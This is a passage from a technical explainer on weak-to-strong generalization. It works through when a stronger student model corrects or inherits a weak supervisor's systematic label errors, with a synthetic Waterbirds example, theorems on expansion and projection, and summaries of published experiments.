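4. Each correction is also a disagreement with the weak labels. If the student disagrees with only a few weak labels, and many of those disagreements are corrections, it has made few mistakes on the correctly labelled examples.

Let ρ be the supervisor's error rate on the set, d the share of examples where the student disagrees with the weak label, and u the share where the student is not robust. Lang and colleagues' correction theorem is

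student's error ≤ d + ρ(1 − 3c/2) + 2ρu / (1 − 2ρ)

The expansion must hold for every part U that contains more than a share q of the correctly labelled examples, with q below ¾(1 − 2ρ). The share of the set on which the student disagrees with the weak label or is not robust must also be at most (1 − ρ + 3cρ)/4. Without expansion, one could only bound the student's error by d + ρ. For a robust student with ρ = 10%, d = 10% and c = 0.8, the theorem limits the error to 8%, below the supervisor's 10%, while d + ρ is 20%.

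A student that copied the supervisor exactly would have d = 0, which makes the first two terms small. But it would also label neighbours differently wherever a wrong label is next to a correct one, so u would be large and the last term would cancel the benefit.

For a student that is robust everywhere, a tighter version of the theorem gives

student's error ≤ (d − ρ(2c′ − 1)) / (1 − 2c′ρ), where c′ = c / (1 − ρ + cρ)

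This lowers the limit in the example from 8% to 4.4%. When c = 1, the limit becomes (d − ρ)/(1 − 2ρ), which is the result of solving the earlier formula for random flips, d = ρ + (1 − 2ρ)e, for the student's error e. So with full expansion and a robust student, fixed mistakes do no more harm than random ones.

### Applying the theory to a minority group

The theory allows any division of the data into sets whose examples share a true label, so a set can also be a group, such as all landbirds on water. Labeller B mislabels 70% of that set. The theorem assumes that the supervisor mislabels fewer than half, so it gives no guarantee here.

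The proof also implies that a student can overturn correct labels when they are in the minority, just as it corrects wrong ones, although Lang and colleagues do not draw this conclusion. The proof requires a label that is constant on the set and that the supervisor assigns more than half the time, whether or not that label is true. "Waterbird" meets this requirement for landbirds on water, because labeller B assigns it to 70% of them. Measured against that label, B's error rate is 30%. Suppose the student is robust, the expansion is c = 1, and the student disagrees with 30% of the weak labels. The tighter bound is then (0.3 − 0.3)/(1 − 0.6) = 0, so the student calls every landbird on water a waterbird.

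Using whole classes as sets satisfies the assumption but hides the problem. Labeller B mislabels 270 of the 5,000 landbirds, or 5.4%. Suppose neighbours always share both the kind of bird and the background.

| Landbirds | On land | On water |
|---|---|---|
| Correct weak label | 4,655 | 75 |
| Wrong weak label | 95 | 175 |

The local-majority student is right on the 4,655 correctly labelled pictures of landbirds on land. These are 98.4% of the correctly labelled landbirds, but only 95 of the 270 wrongly labelled landbirds (35.2%) are neighbours of any of them, so c is about 0.36. The student's predictions differ from the weak labels on 95 + 75 = 170 pictures, so d is 3.4%. With these values, the tighter bound is 5.0%, exactly the student's real error rate on landbirds. The theorem therefore correctly guarantees that the error rate for landbirds as a class falls from 5.4% to 5.0%, even though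 the student still misclassifies every landbird on water.

### The film-review test

Lang and colleagues tested their theory on film reviews from IMDb. The supervisor was their rule based on "incredible" and "horrible", which labels a review by whichever word occurs more often. The student was a linear classifier on top of SentenceBERT, a pretrained model that turns a text into a list of numbers. They used paraphrases as neighbours and had GPT-4 write some of them, so that a wrongly labelled review could have a neighbour containing the word that gives the correct label. Finding the exact expansion is computationally infeasible, so they estimated it by training students on many samples of the data and taking the lowest value they found.

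| | Negative reviews | Positive reviews |
|---|---|---|
| Rule's error rate (ρ) | 11% | 33% |
| Student's disagreement with the rule (d) | 12% | 29% |
| Measured expansion (c) | 0.85 | 0.50 |
| Upper bound on the student's error | 5% | 37% |
| Student's actual error | 4% | 35% |

The student's error rate was less than half the rule's on negative reviews but slightly higher than the rule's on positive reviews, even though the rule was wrong on only a third of those. So a rule being wrong on less than half of a set does not guarantee that the student will correct its errors there. The student's figures are the worst of five training runs, so some runs may have done slightly better than the rule on positive reviews.

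The theory correctly distinguished the two cases, since the bound was below the rule's error rate for negative reviews and above it for positive ones. Both bounds match the tighter formula with the share of non-robust examples set to zero, so they are somewhat optimistic if the student was not fully robust to paraphrasing.

Lang and colleagues also measured expansion in the other direction, from wrongly labelled reviews to correctly labelled ones. An earlier theorem by Wei and colleagues, which they restate, requires this expansion to be greater than ρ/(1 − ρ). This means that any sizeable set of reviews that are wrongly labelled and that the student also gets wrong must have more correctly labelled neighbours than it has members, which is close to requiring that correct labels outnumber wrong ones nearby. Negative reviews met the requirement (0.17 measured, 0.12 required), but positive reviews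 did not (0.32 measured, 0.49 required). Lang and colleagues present the result for positive reviews as a weakness of the earlier theorem, which gives no guarantee for them, while their own theorem still gives a bound. However, the requirement correctly indicated whether correction would happen in both classes.

This test uses classes as its sets, not groups defined by a spurious feature, and covers only one rule, one data set and one type of student. It does not show why the student failed on positive reviews. The reason may be that some kinds of positive review had mostly wrong labels, as labeller B's landbirds on water do, even though the class as a whole did not.

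### Estimating local error rates

Checking the condition requires some true labels, because errors can't be identified from the weak labels alone. If the groups are known, it is best to sample from each one separately. If 70% of the minority group's weak labels are flipped, a sample of 58 minority pictures with true labels has at least a 99% chance of showing a majority of errors, by the same bound as in the voting argument. If the minority group makes up 5% of all pictures, a random sample of all pictures would need about 1,160 true labels to include 58 minority examples.

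If the groups are unknown, one can obtain true labels for a random sample and look at the weak labels of each example's nearest neighbours in the student's representation. The share of the sample with mostly wrong labels nearby estimates how often averaging would mislead the student. A sample of 200 would contain only about ten of labeller B's minority pictures, which is enough to raise suspicion but too few for a precise estimate. The sample could also miss a smaller problem group entirely.

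The result of this check depends on which pictures count as neighbours. The calculations for labeller B's minority group assumed that the student separates pictures by background. A student that ignores the background pools all 5,000 landbirds, of which only 5.4% have a wrong label, so the majority vote is right for every landbird, including those on water. Such a student can correct the minority group's errors even though 70% of that group's labels are wrong. Lang and colleagues' theory covers an idealised version of this case, in which the student sees only features that are independent of the supervisor's features given the true class. The expansion is then 1. A local flip rate above one half is therefore a warning about students that separate the groups, and whether a student does so depends partly on which feature helps it fit the weak labels.

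## Checking which feature the weak labels favour

A student that ignores the background can correct labeller B's errors on the minority group, but training on B's labels may teach it to rely on the background. On the 9,500 majority pictures, the bird and the background indicate the same label, so a rule that uses only the bird and a rule that uses only the background match B's labels equally well. Only B's labels on the 500 minority pictures can favour one rule over the other, and 350 of those labels are wrong.

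### Counting the labels each rule matches

Suppose the bird rule always gives the true label, and the background rule always gives the label that the background points to. They match these numbers of weak labels:

| | Bird rule | Background rule |
|---|---|---|
| Labeller A, majority group | 8,987 | 8,987 |
| Labeller A, minority group | 473 | 27 |
| **Labeller A, total** | **9,460** | **9,014** |
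| Labeller B, majority group | 9,310 | 9,310 |
| Labeller B, minority group | 150 | 350 |
| **Labeller B, total** | **9,460** | **9,660** |

The bird rule matches a weak label exactly when the label is correct, and each labeller gives 9,460 correct labels. The background rule matches the correct labels in the majority group and the wrong ones in the minority group. Training on labeller A's labels therefore favours the bird rule, which matches 446 more of them than the background rule does, while training on labeller B's favours the background rule, which matches 200 more than the bird rule does.

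The majority counts cancel, so the bird rule's lead, as a share of all the labels, is

η_u · (1 − 2ρ_minority)

The lead changes sign at a minority flip rate of one half, the same threshold as for a vote among nearby labels. If labeller B's 190 majority errors stay fixed and only its minority error rate changes, the counts are:

| Minority error rate | Supervisor's accuracy | Bird rule matches | Background rule matches | Bird rule's lead |
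|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 96.1% | 9,610 | 9,510 | +100 |
| 50% | 95.6% | 9,560 | 9,560 | 0 |
| 70% | 94.6% | 9,460 | 9,660 | −200 |

The supervisor's accuracy falls by only 1.5 points between the first row and the last, but the labels go from favouring the bird to favouring the background.

More data from the same labeller does not help. Another 90,000 majority pictures would still leave the background rule 200 labels ahead, and more minority pictures labelled by labeller B would widen that lead. With 2,000 minority pictures instead of 500, the background rule would lead by 800 labels.

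*Improving Group Robustness on Spurious Correlation Requires Preciser Group Inference* (Han and Zou, 2024) finds spurious features by comparing two data sets with slightly different mixes of groups. A core feature's link to the true label is the same in both, while a spurious feature's link changes. The method assumes true labels in the training data, and it would give the wrong result with labeller B's labels. If the minority share rose from 5% to 20%, agreement with B's labels would fall from 96.6% to 92.4% for the background and from 94.6% to 84.4% for the bird, so the bird would look like the less stable feature.

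Counting the two minority combinations separately is safer. Suppose a supervisor mislabels 90% of the 250 landbirds on water but only 30% of the 250 waterbirds on land. The background rule then matches 300 of the 500 minority labels, and the bird rule matches 200. A third rule, which answers "waterbird" if the bird is a waterbird or the background is water, matches 400. A student that learned this rule would get every waterbird right and every landbird on water wrong.

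This check compares how often the weak labels agree with the true labels and how often they agree with the suspected spurious feature. Labeller B's labels agree with the true labels 94.6% of the time and with the feature 96.6% of the time. The true labels and the feature differ only on minority pictures, so true labels are worth collecting there. The check requires someone to suspect the right feature.

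### Reliance on spurious features under correct labels

The count shows which rule fits the labels better, but a network may not learn that rule. When the labels are correct, the bird rule matches all 10,000 and the background rule only 9,500, yet networks trained on them often rely on the background.

Sagawa and colleagues ran three such experiments, including the one on Waterbirds that got 60.0% on the worst group. They fine-tuned ResNet-50, an image network, on Waterbirds and on CelebA, a set of celebrity photographs. The CelebA task is to recognise blond hair, and the spurious feature is gender. They also fine-tuned BERT, a language model from 2018, on sentence pairs from MultiNLI.

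| Data set | Training examples | Smallest group | Average test accuracy | Worst-group test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 4,795 | 56 (waterbirds on land) | 97.3% | 60.0% |
| CelebA | 162,770 | 1,387 (blond men) | 94.8% | 41.1% |
| MultiNLI | 206,175 | 1,521 (second sentence follows and contains a negation) | 82.5% | 65.7% |

These networks classified at least 99.9% of the training examples correctly even in their worst group. They had fitted the minority examples without learning a rule that worked on new ones. When Sagawa and colleagues added a strong penalty on large weights, so that the network could no longer fit every Waterbirds picture, it misclassified most of the minority examples. Average test accuracy was 95.7%, but worst-group accuracy was 35.7% in training and 21.3% in testing.

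Larger models can make more errors on their worst group, even though they have more capacity to learn both features. Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues (2020) showed this in *An Investigation of Why Overparameterization Exacerbates Spurious Correlations*. They trained networks of increasing width on CelebA, and on Waterbirds they trained linear classifiers on up to 10,000 random combinations of a pretrained network's features. They gave each group equal weight in the training loss, which should have helped the minority. On CelebA, the narrowest network misclassified 25.6% of its worst test group, while networks wide enough to fit every training label misclassified over 60%. On Waterbirds, the lowest worst-group error was 26.6%, from a classifier with 90 random features, while classifiers large enough to fit every training label had worst-group errors of at least 42.4%. Average error fell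 as model size increased on both data sets.

Their explanation is that a model able to fit every label must memorise whatever its general rule gets wrong, and that training tends towards solutions that require less memorising. They supported this with a simulation of 3,000 examples, 90% of them in the majority group, in which the core feature was much noisier than the spurious one. Larger models did worse on the minority in the simulation too, but not when the groups were equal in size or when there was no spurious feature. They also analysed the effect mathematically, but only for linear models.

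To fit every weak label, a student that uses a rule must memorise the examples whose labels the rule fails to match. For labeller A, there are 540 such examples with the bird rule and 986 with the background rule. For labeller B, there are 540 with the bird rule and 340 with the background rule. So even a student large enough to fit all of labeller B's labels would have less to memorise if it used the background.

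### Simplicity bias

*Simplicity bias* is the tendency of ordinary training to find simple rules even when more complex ones fit the data equally well or better. It often helps, because simple rules tend to carry over to new examples, but it does harm when the spurious feature is the simpler one.

Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020), in *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, measured a feature's simplicity by how few straight pieces a boundary needs to separate the classes as well as that feature allows. In one of their data sets, each picture shows a handwritten zero above a photograph of a car or a handwritten one above a photograph of a truck, so either half is enough to identify the class. The trained network's performance dropped to chance when they shuffled the digits between test pictures but did not change when they shuffled the photographs, which shows that the network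 was using only the digits.

In a harder case from their synthetic data, the simple feature could give at most 95% accuracy while each complex feature could give 100%, and the networks still relied only on the simple one. This is close to Waterbirds, where the background indicates the correct label for 95% of the training pictures. Neither combining several networks nor training on inputs slightly altered to fool the network solved the problem.

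The effect is probably less extreme in practice. *Hierarchical Simplicity Bias of Neural Networks* (2023) finds that complex features keep some influence when the simple features are predictive only for certain subgroups. It also cites earlier work in which networks with a spurious bias had still learned the core feature, and retraining only the last layer on suitable data recovered it. A network that relies on the background may therefore still contain information about the bird.

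*On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning* (2023) distinguishes how well a feature predicts the label from its *availability*, meaning how easily a network can extract it. It finds that a network can rely more on an available feature than on a more predictive one, and that common vision models use non-core features more than the statistics justify. *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK* (2026) adds that a spurious feature becomes more available as its correlation with the label rises. Labeller B's labels agree with the background on 96.6% of pictures and labeller A's on 90.1%, so the background may also be easier to learn from B's labels than from A's.

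### The price of a more complex rule

Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, put simplicity and fit on one scale by treating learning as data compression. The cost of a rule is the number of bits needed to describe the rule itself, plus the number needed to record the labels given the rule's predictions. The first part is fixed and the second grows with the number of examples N:

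total cost = (bits to describe the rule) + N · (bits per label)

A rule's complexity is estimated from how quickly a network learns the feature, so a simple rule is one that takes few examples to learn. The theory predicts that a network uses the rule with the lowest sum of complexity and prediction error over the training data. As the amount of data grows, the preferred rule shifts from the simplest one to the one that predicts the labels best.

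Marty and colleagues tested this on handwritten digits. The task was to tell whether a digit was above or below five, and the digit's colour and a small watermark gave extra clues whose reliability could be adjusted. They trained networks from scratch on data sets of different sizes and recorded when the networks switched from one feature to another. The predicted and observed switching points correlated at 0.976, although the networks switched gradually and the theory predicts a sudden switch.

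The same calculation applies to the two labellers. If a rule matches a share m of the labels and is equally confident in all its answers, encoding each label takes an average of −m log₂ m − (1 − m) log₂(1 − m) bits. Suppose the bird rule takes 1,000 more bits to describe than the background rule (an invented figure).

| Labels | Bits per label, bird rule | Bits per label, background rule | Pictures needed before the bird rule is cheaper |
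|---|---|---|---|
| All correct | 0 | 0.286 | 3,500 |
| Labeller A | 0.303 | 0.465 | 6,200 |
| 2% majority errors, 40% minority errors | 0.238 | 0.282 | 22,500 |
| 2% majority errors, 50% minority errors | 0.260 | 0.260 | never |
| Labeller B | 0.303 | 0.214 | never |

Random errors delay the switch to the bird rule, and more data makes up for them. Errors on 40% of the minority group delay it much longer, although the labels still favour the bird rule. So this student needs the bird rule to match more labels than the background rule does, but a small lead may not be enough with the data available. Under labeller B's labels, the background rule is both simpler and a better fit, however much data there is.

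### Results with pretrained models

Larger models do not always make the problem worse. In *The Group Robustness is in the Details*, LaBonte, Hill and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned two families of pretrained models (ConvNeXt-V2 for images and BERT for text) on correct labels, in sizes from a few million to about 100 million parameters. Larger models generally did better on the worst group, but only with the right kind of class balancing. With the wrong kind or none, they did no better or did worse. The best worst-group accuracies for the base-size models were 81.1% on Waterbirds, 74.1% on CelebA and 77.6% on CivilComments, where the task is to recognise toxic online comments.

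These results are much better than the older ones, but the Waterbirds model still misclassified almost a fifth of its worst group after training on correct labels. Class-balancing would also have no effect on labeller B's weak labels, which are already split evenly between 5,000 "landbird" and 5,000 "waterbird" labels.

Newer models often do better still. *Birds of a Feather Flock Together* (2026) reports 92.5% average accuracy and 85.8% worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds for a baseline built on CLIP, a model pretrained on captioned pictures. For text, *Whitening Improves Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Linear Probes* (2026) trains linear classifiers on models' features and finds much higher worst-group accuracy on MultiNLI with DeBERTa-v3 than with the older BERT. Whitening, which rescales the features so that they are uncorrelated and vary equally, generally improved worst-group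 accuracy. This suggests that the classifiers rely on spurious features partly because those features are prominent in the representation.

The pretraining method matters as well as the size of the model. *Token-Based Detection of Spurious Correlations in Vision Transformers* (2025) compared three image models with the same architecture. On correctly classified pictures, the model pretrained with DINO, a method that uses no labels, relied less on regions outside the object than the other two. *Dataset Distillation for Pre-Trained Self-Supervised Vision Models* (2025) trained classifiers on one picture per class from Spawrious, a data set whose backgrounds are misleading at test time. With randomly chosen pictures, accuracy was 68.1% on DINOv2's features, 46.2% on CLIP's and 31.8% on MoCo-v3's.

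The order changed on Waterbirds, where CLIP came first with 71.9% and DINOv2 last with 57.1%. These results are hard to interpret because about 78% of the test pictures are landbirds, so always answering "landbird" would have beaten every model. Still, a good result on one data set is weak evidence that a model will ignore the spurious feature in another.

Some tests may also exaggerate the role of the background. CounterAnimals is a set of animal pictures meant to reveal reliance on backgrounds, but *Concept Regions Matter* (2025) attributes much of CLIP's drop in accuracy on it to unusual viewpoints, differences in scale and confusion between similar species.

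Most of the models in these recent papers were released between 2021 and 2023, so the papers provide little direct evidence about the largest current models. The results show that better pretraining can improve worst-group accuracy a lot when the labels are correct. But with labels like labeller B's, the student would have to rely on the bird even though the background fits the labels better.

### Can pretraining outweigh the labels?

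A pretrained student may already represent birds so well that the bird rule is easier for it to learn than the background rule. Marty and colleagues suggest a mechanism of this kind, in which pretraining on varied data has already supplied part of the description of the core feature. In the calculation above, the 1,000 bits would then favour the bird rule.

But labeller B's labels take 0.089 more bits per picture to encode under the bird rule than under the background rule, so a 1,000-bit advantage would be gone after about 11,200 pictures. With more pictures than that, the background rule gives the shorter total code. Marty and colleagues saw the same pattern with their watermarks, which predicted the labels better than the digits did but took longer to learn. The networks relied on the digits most at intermediate amounts of data and switched to the watermarks with more data. If a student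 prefers the core feature, a smaller set of weak labels could therefore be safer than a larger one from the same supervisor.

One can test for such a preference by training the student only on majority pictures and testing it on minority ones. Both rules match the training labels, so the student's answers on the minority pictures depend on which rule it prefers. The test needs true labels for only a modest number of minority pictures. *Birds of a Feather Flock Together* includes a version of Waterbirds in which the background matches the bird in every training picture. The paper's method, which makes CLIP's representation less sensitive to backgrounds, was almost as robust on this version as on the usual one. CLIP's features must therefore have contained usable information about the bird apart from the background, although it took a special method to exploit it.

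Testing on ordinary data can't replace such a test. *Spurious Correlations in High Dimensional Regression* (2025) proves that a regression model's reliance on a spurious feature can reduce its error on test data with the same mix of examples as the training data. Someone who picks the student with the best average score could therefore pick the one that uses the background more.

### What theory says about pretraining

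Two theory papers from May 2026 prove that pretraining helps a student learn from a weak supervisor, but both restrict the supervisor's errors.

Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Blessing of Pre-training in Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, study a setting where the true answer depends on a single direction in the space of inputs. The supervisor uses a somewhat wrong direction. The inputs vary more along one direction than along any other, and pretraining means finding that direction from unlabelled data. The argument has these steps:

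1. A student that starts from a random direction makes almost no progress, even with true labels, because the noise in each training step swamps the signal.
2. There is a region around the true direction in which the average training step pulls the student towards the truth, apart from a limited push by the supervisor's errors.
3. If the direction found in pretraining is close enough to the true one, the student starts inside this region and, with high probability, stays there.
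4. The student approaches the truth until the supervisor's errors and the noise from the step size stop it.

The limit on the student's expected squared distance from the true direction tends, as training continues, towards

7δG/μ + 2φ²/μ²

Here φ bounds how far the weak labels can shift the average training step, and μ measures how strongly the loss pulls towards the truth. The first term comes from the noise, where δ sets the step size and G bounds the size of the steps. The supervisor's direction must correlate positively with the true one, and φ must be small compared with μ. The supervisor is a fixed function, so its errors can be systematic, but their overall effect must be limited.

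The theorem bounds the student's distance from the truth but does not compare it with the supervisor's, so it does not by itself guarantee that the student will outperform its supervisor. In simulations, a well-initialised student overtook its supervisor, but with long training its error slowly rose back towards the supervisor's.

Yao and colleagues do not model groups or spurious features, but their guarantee requires the direction of greatest variation to be close to the true one. If backgrounds vary more than birds do, pretraining in their model finds the background, and the guarantee no longer applies. The theory therefore assumes that pretraining favours the core feature.

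They also tested 154 versions of Pythia-6.9B and 317 of OLMo-7B, saved at different stages of pretraining. Models with about a billion parameters supplied the weak labels, which marked answers as helpful or harmless. Roughly the first 15 versions of Pythia failed to benefit as students, while later versions overtook the supervisor and then levelled off. For Pythia on the harmlessness data, the accuracy of a linear classifier on the model's features accounted for about 90% of the variation in the student's performance. This convenient predictor may fail with spurious features, because a linear classifier could score 95% on Waterbirds-like data by using only the background.

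Pretraining has a different role in *The Mechanism of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Awano and Suzuki, 2026). The student is a two-layer network that learns a reward made up of several tasks, each depending on one direction in the input space. Pretraining gives it a small subspace that contains the direction for the target task, but not the direction itself. Awano and Suzuki prove that training on weak labels then aligns many of the student's neurons closely with the target direction. The number of steps this takes grows roughly as s^(3/2), where s is the dimension of the subspace, and depends on the much larger input dimension only through logarithmic factors. In a simulation with s = 128 and 1,024 input dimensions, suitably initialised neurons reached an alignment of about 0.95, where 1 is perfect. The student also retained what it had learned about the other tasks.

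The supervisor has to be almost right already for the theorem to apply. Its average error and the misalignment of its neurons must both be at most on the order of 1/√s, which is about 0.09 in the simulation. Under the theorem, the student cannot become more precise than these errors allow. The student surpasses its supervisor by learning the target task while keeping its other abilities, which the specialised supervisor lacks. This gain is different from correcting wrong labels on the target task.

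This theorem does not cover a supervisor like labeller B, even though its overall accuracy is 94.6%. Awano and Suzuki require every neuron in the supervisor to align with the target direction, and note that their bound fails if even one does not. A network that relies heavily on the background would have neurons that respond to it, which would violate the condition.

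## Checking whether the student can reproduce the supervisor's mistakes

Labeller B's errors depend on the background, so a student can learn them as a pattern only if it uses the background. A student without that feature can predict B's errors no better than A's random flips. Evaluating a set of weak labels therefore requires examining the student's features as well as the labels.

### The same labels with and without the background

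Let c be the true label, +1 for a waterbird and −1 for a landbird, and let b be the background, +1 for water and −1 for land. Bird and background agree on 95% of the pictures, so the average of c · b is 0.95 − 0.05 = 0.9.

Labeller B is wrong on 2% of the majority group, so its mean label there is (1 − 2 × 0.02)c = 0.96c. It is wrong on 70% of the minority group, where its mean label is (1 − 2 × 0.7)c = −0.4c. Because b equals c in the majority group and −c in the minority group, one formula covers both:

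mean label = 0.28c + 0.68b

With both features and enough data to make sampling noise negligible, a linear student that minimises squared error learns exactly this formula. The background has the larger weight, so it always determines the sign of the output, and the student gets every minority picture wrong.

A student that has only the bird feature can't learn the formula. The best weight it can put on c is the average product of the weak label and c, which is 0.28 + 0.68 × 0.9 = 0.892. Its output, 0.892c, has the right sign on every picture, including the minority ones.

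Labeller A's mean label is 0.892c everywhere, so both students learn 0.892c from A's labels. The bird-only student therefore learns exactly the same rule from either labeller. For that student, B's errors amount to random flips at a rate of 5.4%.

### The part of the error that a student inherits

The same reasoning works for any set of features. Let f be the true answer as a function of the input, and let g = f + e be the supervisor's answer, where e is the supervisor's error. The size of a function is its mean square over the inputs, written ‖·‖². The student can produce only linear combinations of its features, and training picks the combination closest to g, called the *projection* of g.

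1. The error splits into e = e_in + e_out. Here e_in is the closest the student's features can come to e, and e_out is the remainder, whose average product with every feature is zero.
2. Even with true labels, the student would miss whatever part of f its features can't express. Call the mean square of that part A, the clean-label floor.
3. Training on g gives the student the projection of f plus e_in. The missed part of f has zero average product with e_in, so the squares simply add up.

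student's risk = A + ‖e_in‖²

supervisor's risk = ‖e_in‖² + ‖e_out‖²

weak-to-strong gain = ‖e_out‖² − A

The student therefore gets rid of the error it can't express, and pays for this with the part of the truth it can't express.

With true labels of ±1, every wrong label has a squared error of 4, so labellers A and B both have a risk of 4 × 5.4% = 0.216. Their students' risks are:

| Student's features | Clean-label floor A | Error inherited from labeller A | Error inherited from labeller B | Risk after training on A's labels | Risk after training on B's labels |
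|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bird | 0 | 0.012 | 0.012 | 0.012 | 0.012 |
| Bird and background | 0 | 0.012 | 0.100 | 0.012 | 0.100 |
| Background | 0.190 | 0.009 | 0.001 | 0.199 | 0.191 |

The background-only student inherits almost none of B's error but does badly anyway, because of its high floor.

Li and Cai (2026), in *Accuracy Is Not Value*, credit the version with one supervisor and a floor of zero to Charikar, Pabbaraju and Shiragur, who published *Quantifying the Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization* in 2024. In that case the gain equals the *misfit*, the mean squared difference between the student's outputs and the supervisor's labels. A looser form, which *Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Bregman Bias-Variance Decomposition* (2025) restates, is

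student's error ≤ supervisor's error − (misfit − ε)

where ε is a remainder that has to be small for the bound to be useful. That paper complains, with some justice, that inequalities of this kind reveal little about what happens when the student's capacity grows.

Li and Cai extend the identity to several supervisors and argue that a supervisor's own accuracy is the wrong basis for choosing one. In their simplest example, the student can express only one of two directions, and the truth has a component of squared size 2 along the other, so the student's risk is at least 2. The supervisors' average squared error is 5, with 4 in one direction and 1 in the other. If the larger error is in the direction the student can't express, the student's risk is 2 + 1 = 3. If the errors are swapped, it is 2 + 4 = 6. The supervisors are equally accurate in both cases, but the student has a lower error than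 they do in the first and a higher one in the second.

Li and Cai prove that the normal way to weight several supervisors, giving the most weight to those with the smallest errors, can leave the student's excess over its floor any number of times larger than the best weighting would. This happens when one supervisor makes large errors but the student would filter out nearly all of them. In a set of supervisors they constructed, the rank correlation between a supervisor's accuracy and its value to the student was 0.70 when errors pointed in all directions equally and 0.34 when the errors had structure. They leave open how often this weighting problem occurs with real supervisors.

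### Why unlabelled data cannot settle the question

Nobody needs true labels to measure the misfit, so it would be a convenient test if it always equalled the gain. With labeller B's labels it gives the following:

| Student's features | Misfit | Actual gain in squared error |
|---|---|---|
| Bird | 0.204 | 0.204 |
| Bird and background | 0.116 | 0.116 |
| Background | 0.131 | 0.025 |

The background-only student has a larger misfit than the student with both features, but a much smaller gain. For any projection student the exact relation is

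gain = misfit − 2 · average of [true label × (weak label − student's output)]

and the last term can't be computed without true labels. It vanishes when the student's features can express the truth, which is itself an assumption about the truth.

No quantity of pictures and weak labels can distinguish the original task from the task of telling photographs of water from photographs of land. If the task were the second one, the pictures and B's labels would be exactly the same, but b would be the truth, B would be 96.6% accurate, and the student with both features would be right every time. People usually know which task they have in mind, but they may not know which other feature the supervisor was following, and then they can't tell whether the student has learned the task or that feature.

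Li and Cai prove the point with three independent coin tosses u, z and v, each equal to ±1. The student's inputs are only u and z. The supervisor outputs 2u + z + v, so the student learns 2u + z. If the truth is u/2 + v, the supervisor's risk is 3.25 and the student's is 4.25. If the truth is −u/2 − v, the risks are 11.25 and 8.25. The student's risk is therefore 1 higher than the supervisor's in the first case and 3 lower in the second, although the inputs, the supervisor's outputs and the student are identical in both. Under at least one of these truths, any method without true labels must be wrong at least half the time about whether the student has lower risk than the supervisor.

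A fairly small number of true labels can fill the gap, because only one average is missing for each student under consideration. The number needed grows with the noise in the labels and with the inverse square of the gain. The sample must also include the relevant kinds of input. If a kind of input has probability p, a random sample of n misses it with probability (1 − p)ⁿ, a quantity that also appears in Li and Cai's formula for the loss from rare inputs. Waterbirds on land make up 56 of the 4,795 training pictures in the Waterbirds dataset, so a random sample of 200 would include none of them about one time in ten.

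### Students that use the background only a little

In a projection, a feature is either available or missing. Most training methods also favour small weights. This discourages the use of a faint feature, which needs a large weight, but doesn't rule it out. The simplest example is ridge regression, which adds a penalty on the squared weights to the squared error.

Suppose the student represents the background at half the strength of the bird, so it needs twice the weight for the same effect. It minimises the total squared error over N pictures plus 100 times the sum of its squared weights. With labeller B's labels, and ignoring sampling noise, its output depends on N as follows:

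| Pictures N | Effect of the bird | Effect of the background | Minority accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.56 | 0.30 | 100% |
| 10,000 | 0.37 | 0.58 | 0% |
| 100,000 | 0.29 | 0.67 | 0% |
| Unlimited | 0.28 | 0.68 | 0% |

The switch comes at about 3,470 pictures. The penalty stays fixed while the total error grows with the data, so even a faint feature becomes worth using once the data set is large enough. With labeller A's labels, the bird has the larger effect at every N. As in the earlier description-length calculation, a preference for the core feature protects the student only up to some number of labels.

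In *On the Mechanisms of Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Moniri and Hassani (2025) prove that a student can outperform its supervisor when its penalty on the weights suits the target better than the supervisor's does. The student's advantage with 1,000 pictures in the table comes from such a penalty, which falls more heavily on the background. Moniri and Hassani also show that a student can make up for a supervisor trained with too weak a penalty. In their nonlinear model, the student learns the task's easy features from its supervisor and gets harder ones, which the supervisor can't capture, from its own pretraining.

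With a penalty, the student's risk no longer equals the floor plus the inherited error. Li and Cai give the example of a student that halves every answer it learns. If the correct answer is 1, the student answers 1/2 after training on true labels, but 1 after training on labels from a supervisor that wrongly answers 2. Weak labels can therefore cancel a student's own bias, so its risk with true labels isn't always a lower limit on its risk with weak ones.

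The restriction to squared error matters more for classification, because a lower squared error can come with lower accuracy. A student trained on labels with 20% flipped at random outputs 0.6c, which classifies every picture correctly but has a squared error of (1 − 0.6)² = 0.16. After training on B's labels, the student with both features has a lower squared error, 0.100, but misclassifies the whole minority group. On a balanced test set, that student has a lower squared error than labeller B (0.98 against 1.44) but also lower accuracy (50% against 64%). Anyone who uses these identities to choose labels for a classifier should also check the sign of the output in each group.

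Li and Cai's results also require the same linear learner for every set of labels. A linear classifier on frozen features meets this requirement if it minimises squared error and keeps the same settings throughout. Ordinary fine-tuning changes the features, so a background feature that is faint at the start can become prominent during training. All their experiments use synthetic data.

### OpenAI's experiments with easily imitated errors

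In 2023, Burns and colleagues ran an experiment close to the linear calculation. They trained linear classifiers on the first k internal features that a mid-sized model from the GPT-4 family computes for SciQ, a set of science questions. A student with more features than its supervisor had all of the supervisor's features, so it could copy every mistake. The supervisors trained on 10,000 examples and labelled another 13,000 for the students.

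The students barely improved on their supervisors. They agreed with the supervisors' labels much more often than those labels were correct, so they had learned the errors too. Agreement was still below 100%, which Burns and colleagues attribute to limited data and a light penalty on the weights.

They then replaced the supervisors' labels with true labels flipped at random, at rates that matched the supervisors' accuracies. Students trained on these became substantially more accurate than their labels. In a third version, they added random flips to the labels of a supervisor with 300 features. A student with all the features reached roughly the accuracy that supervisor had before the flips. This is the most informative of the three results because both kinds of error were in the same label set, and the student averaged away the random flips but kept the supervisor's own mistakes.

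In a further experiment, Burns and colleagues made imitation trivial for full language models by adding to every prompt a sentence that stated the weak label as an opinion and asked the model for its own. In the terms used above, this gives the student a feature equal to the weak label. A student that uses only this feature reproduces every weak label exactly, so its gain is zero.

| Average PGR | Weak label in the prompt | Original tasks |
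|---|---|---|
| Plain fine-tuning | 0.002 ± 0.003 | about 0.2 |
| With the confidence loss | 0.046 ± 0.108 | about 0.8 |

The *confidence loss* is an extra training term that rewards the student for being confident in its own answers, including where they contradict the weak labels. It still helped on several tasks, but its average is not clearly different from zero. The test is deliberately extreme. A real student has to work out what the supervisor would answer, whereas here the prompt contained the answer, during testing as well as training. (The same paper compares six label sets of equal accuracy on language tasks, which is a less artificial test of error structure.)

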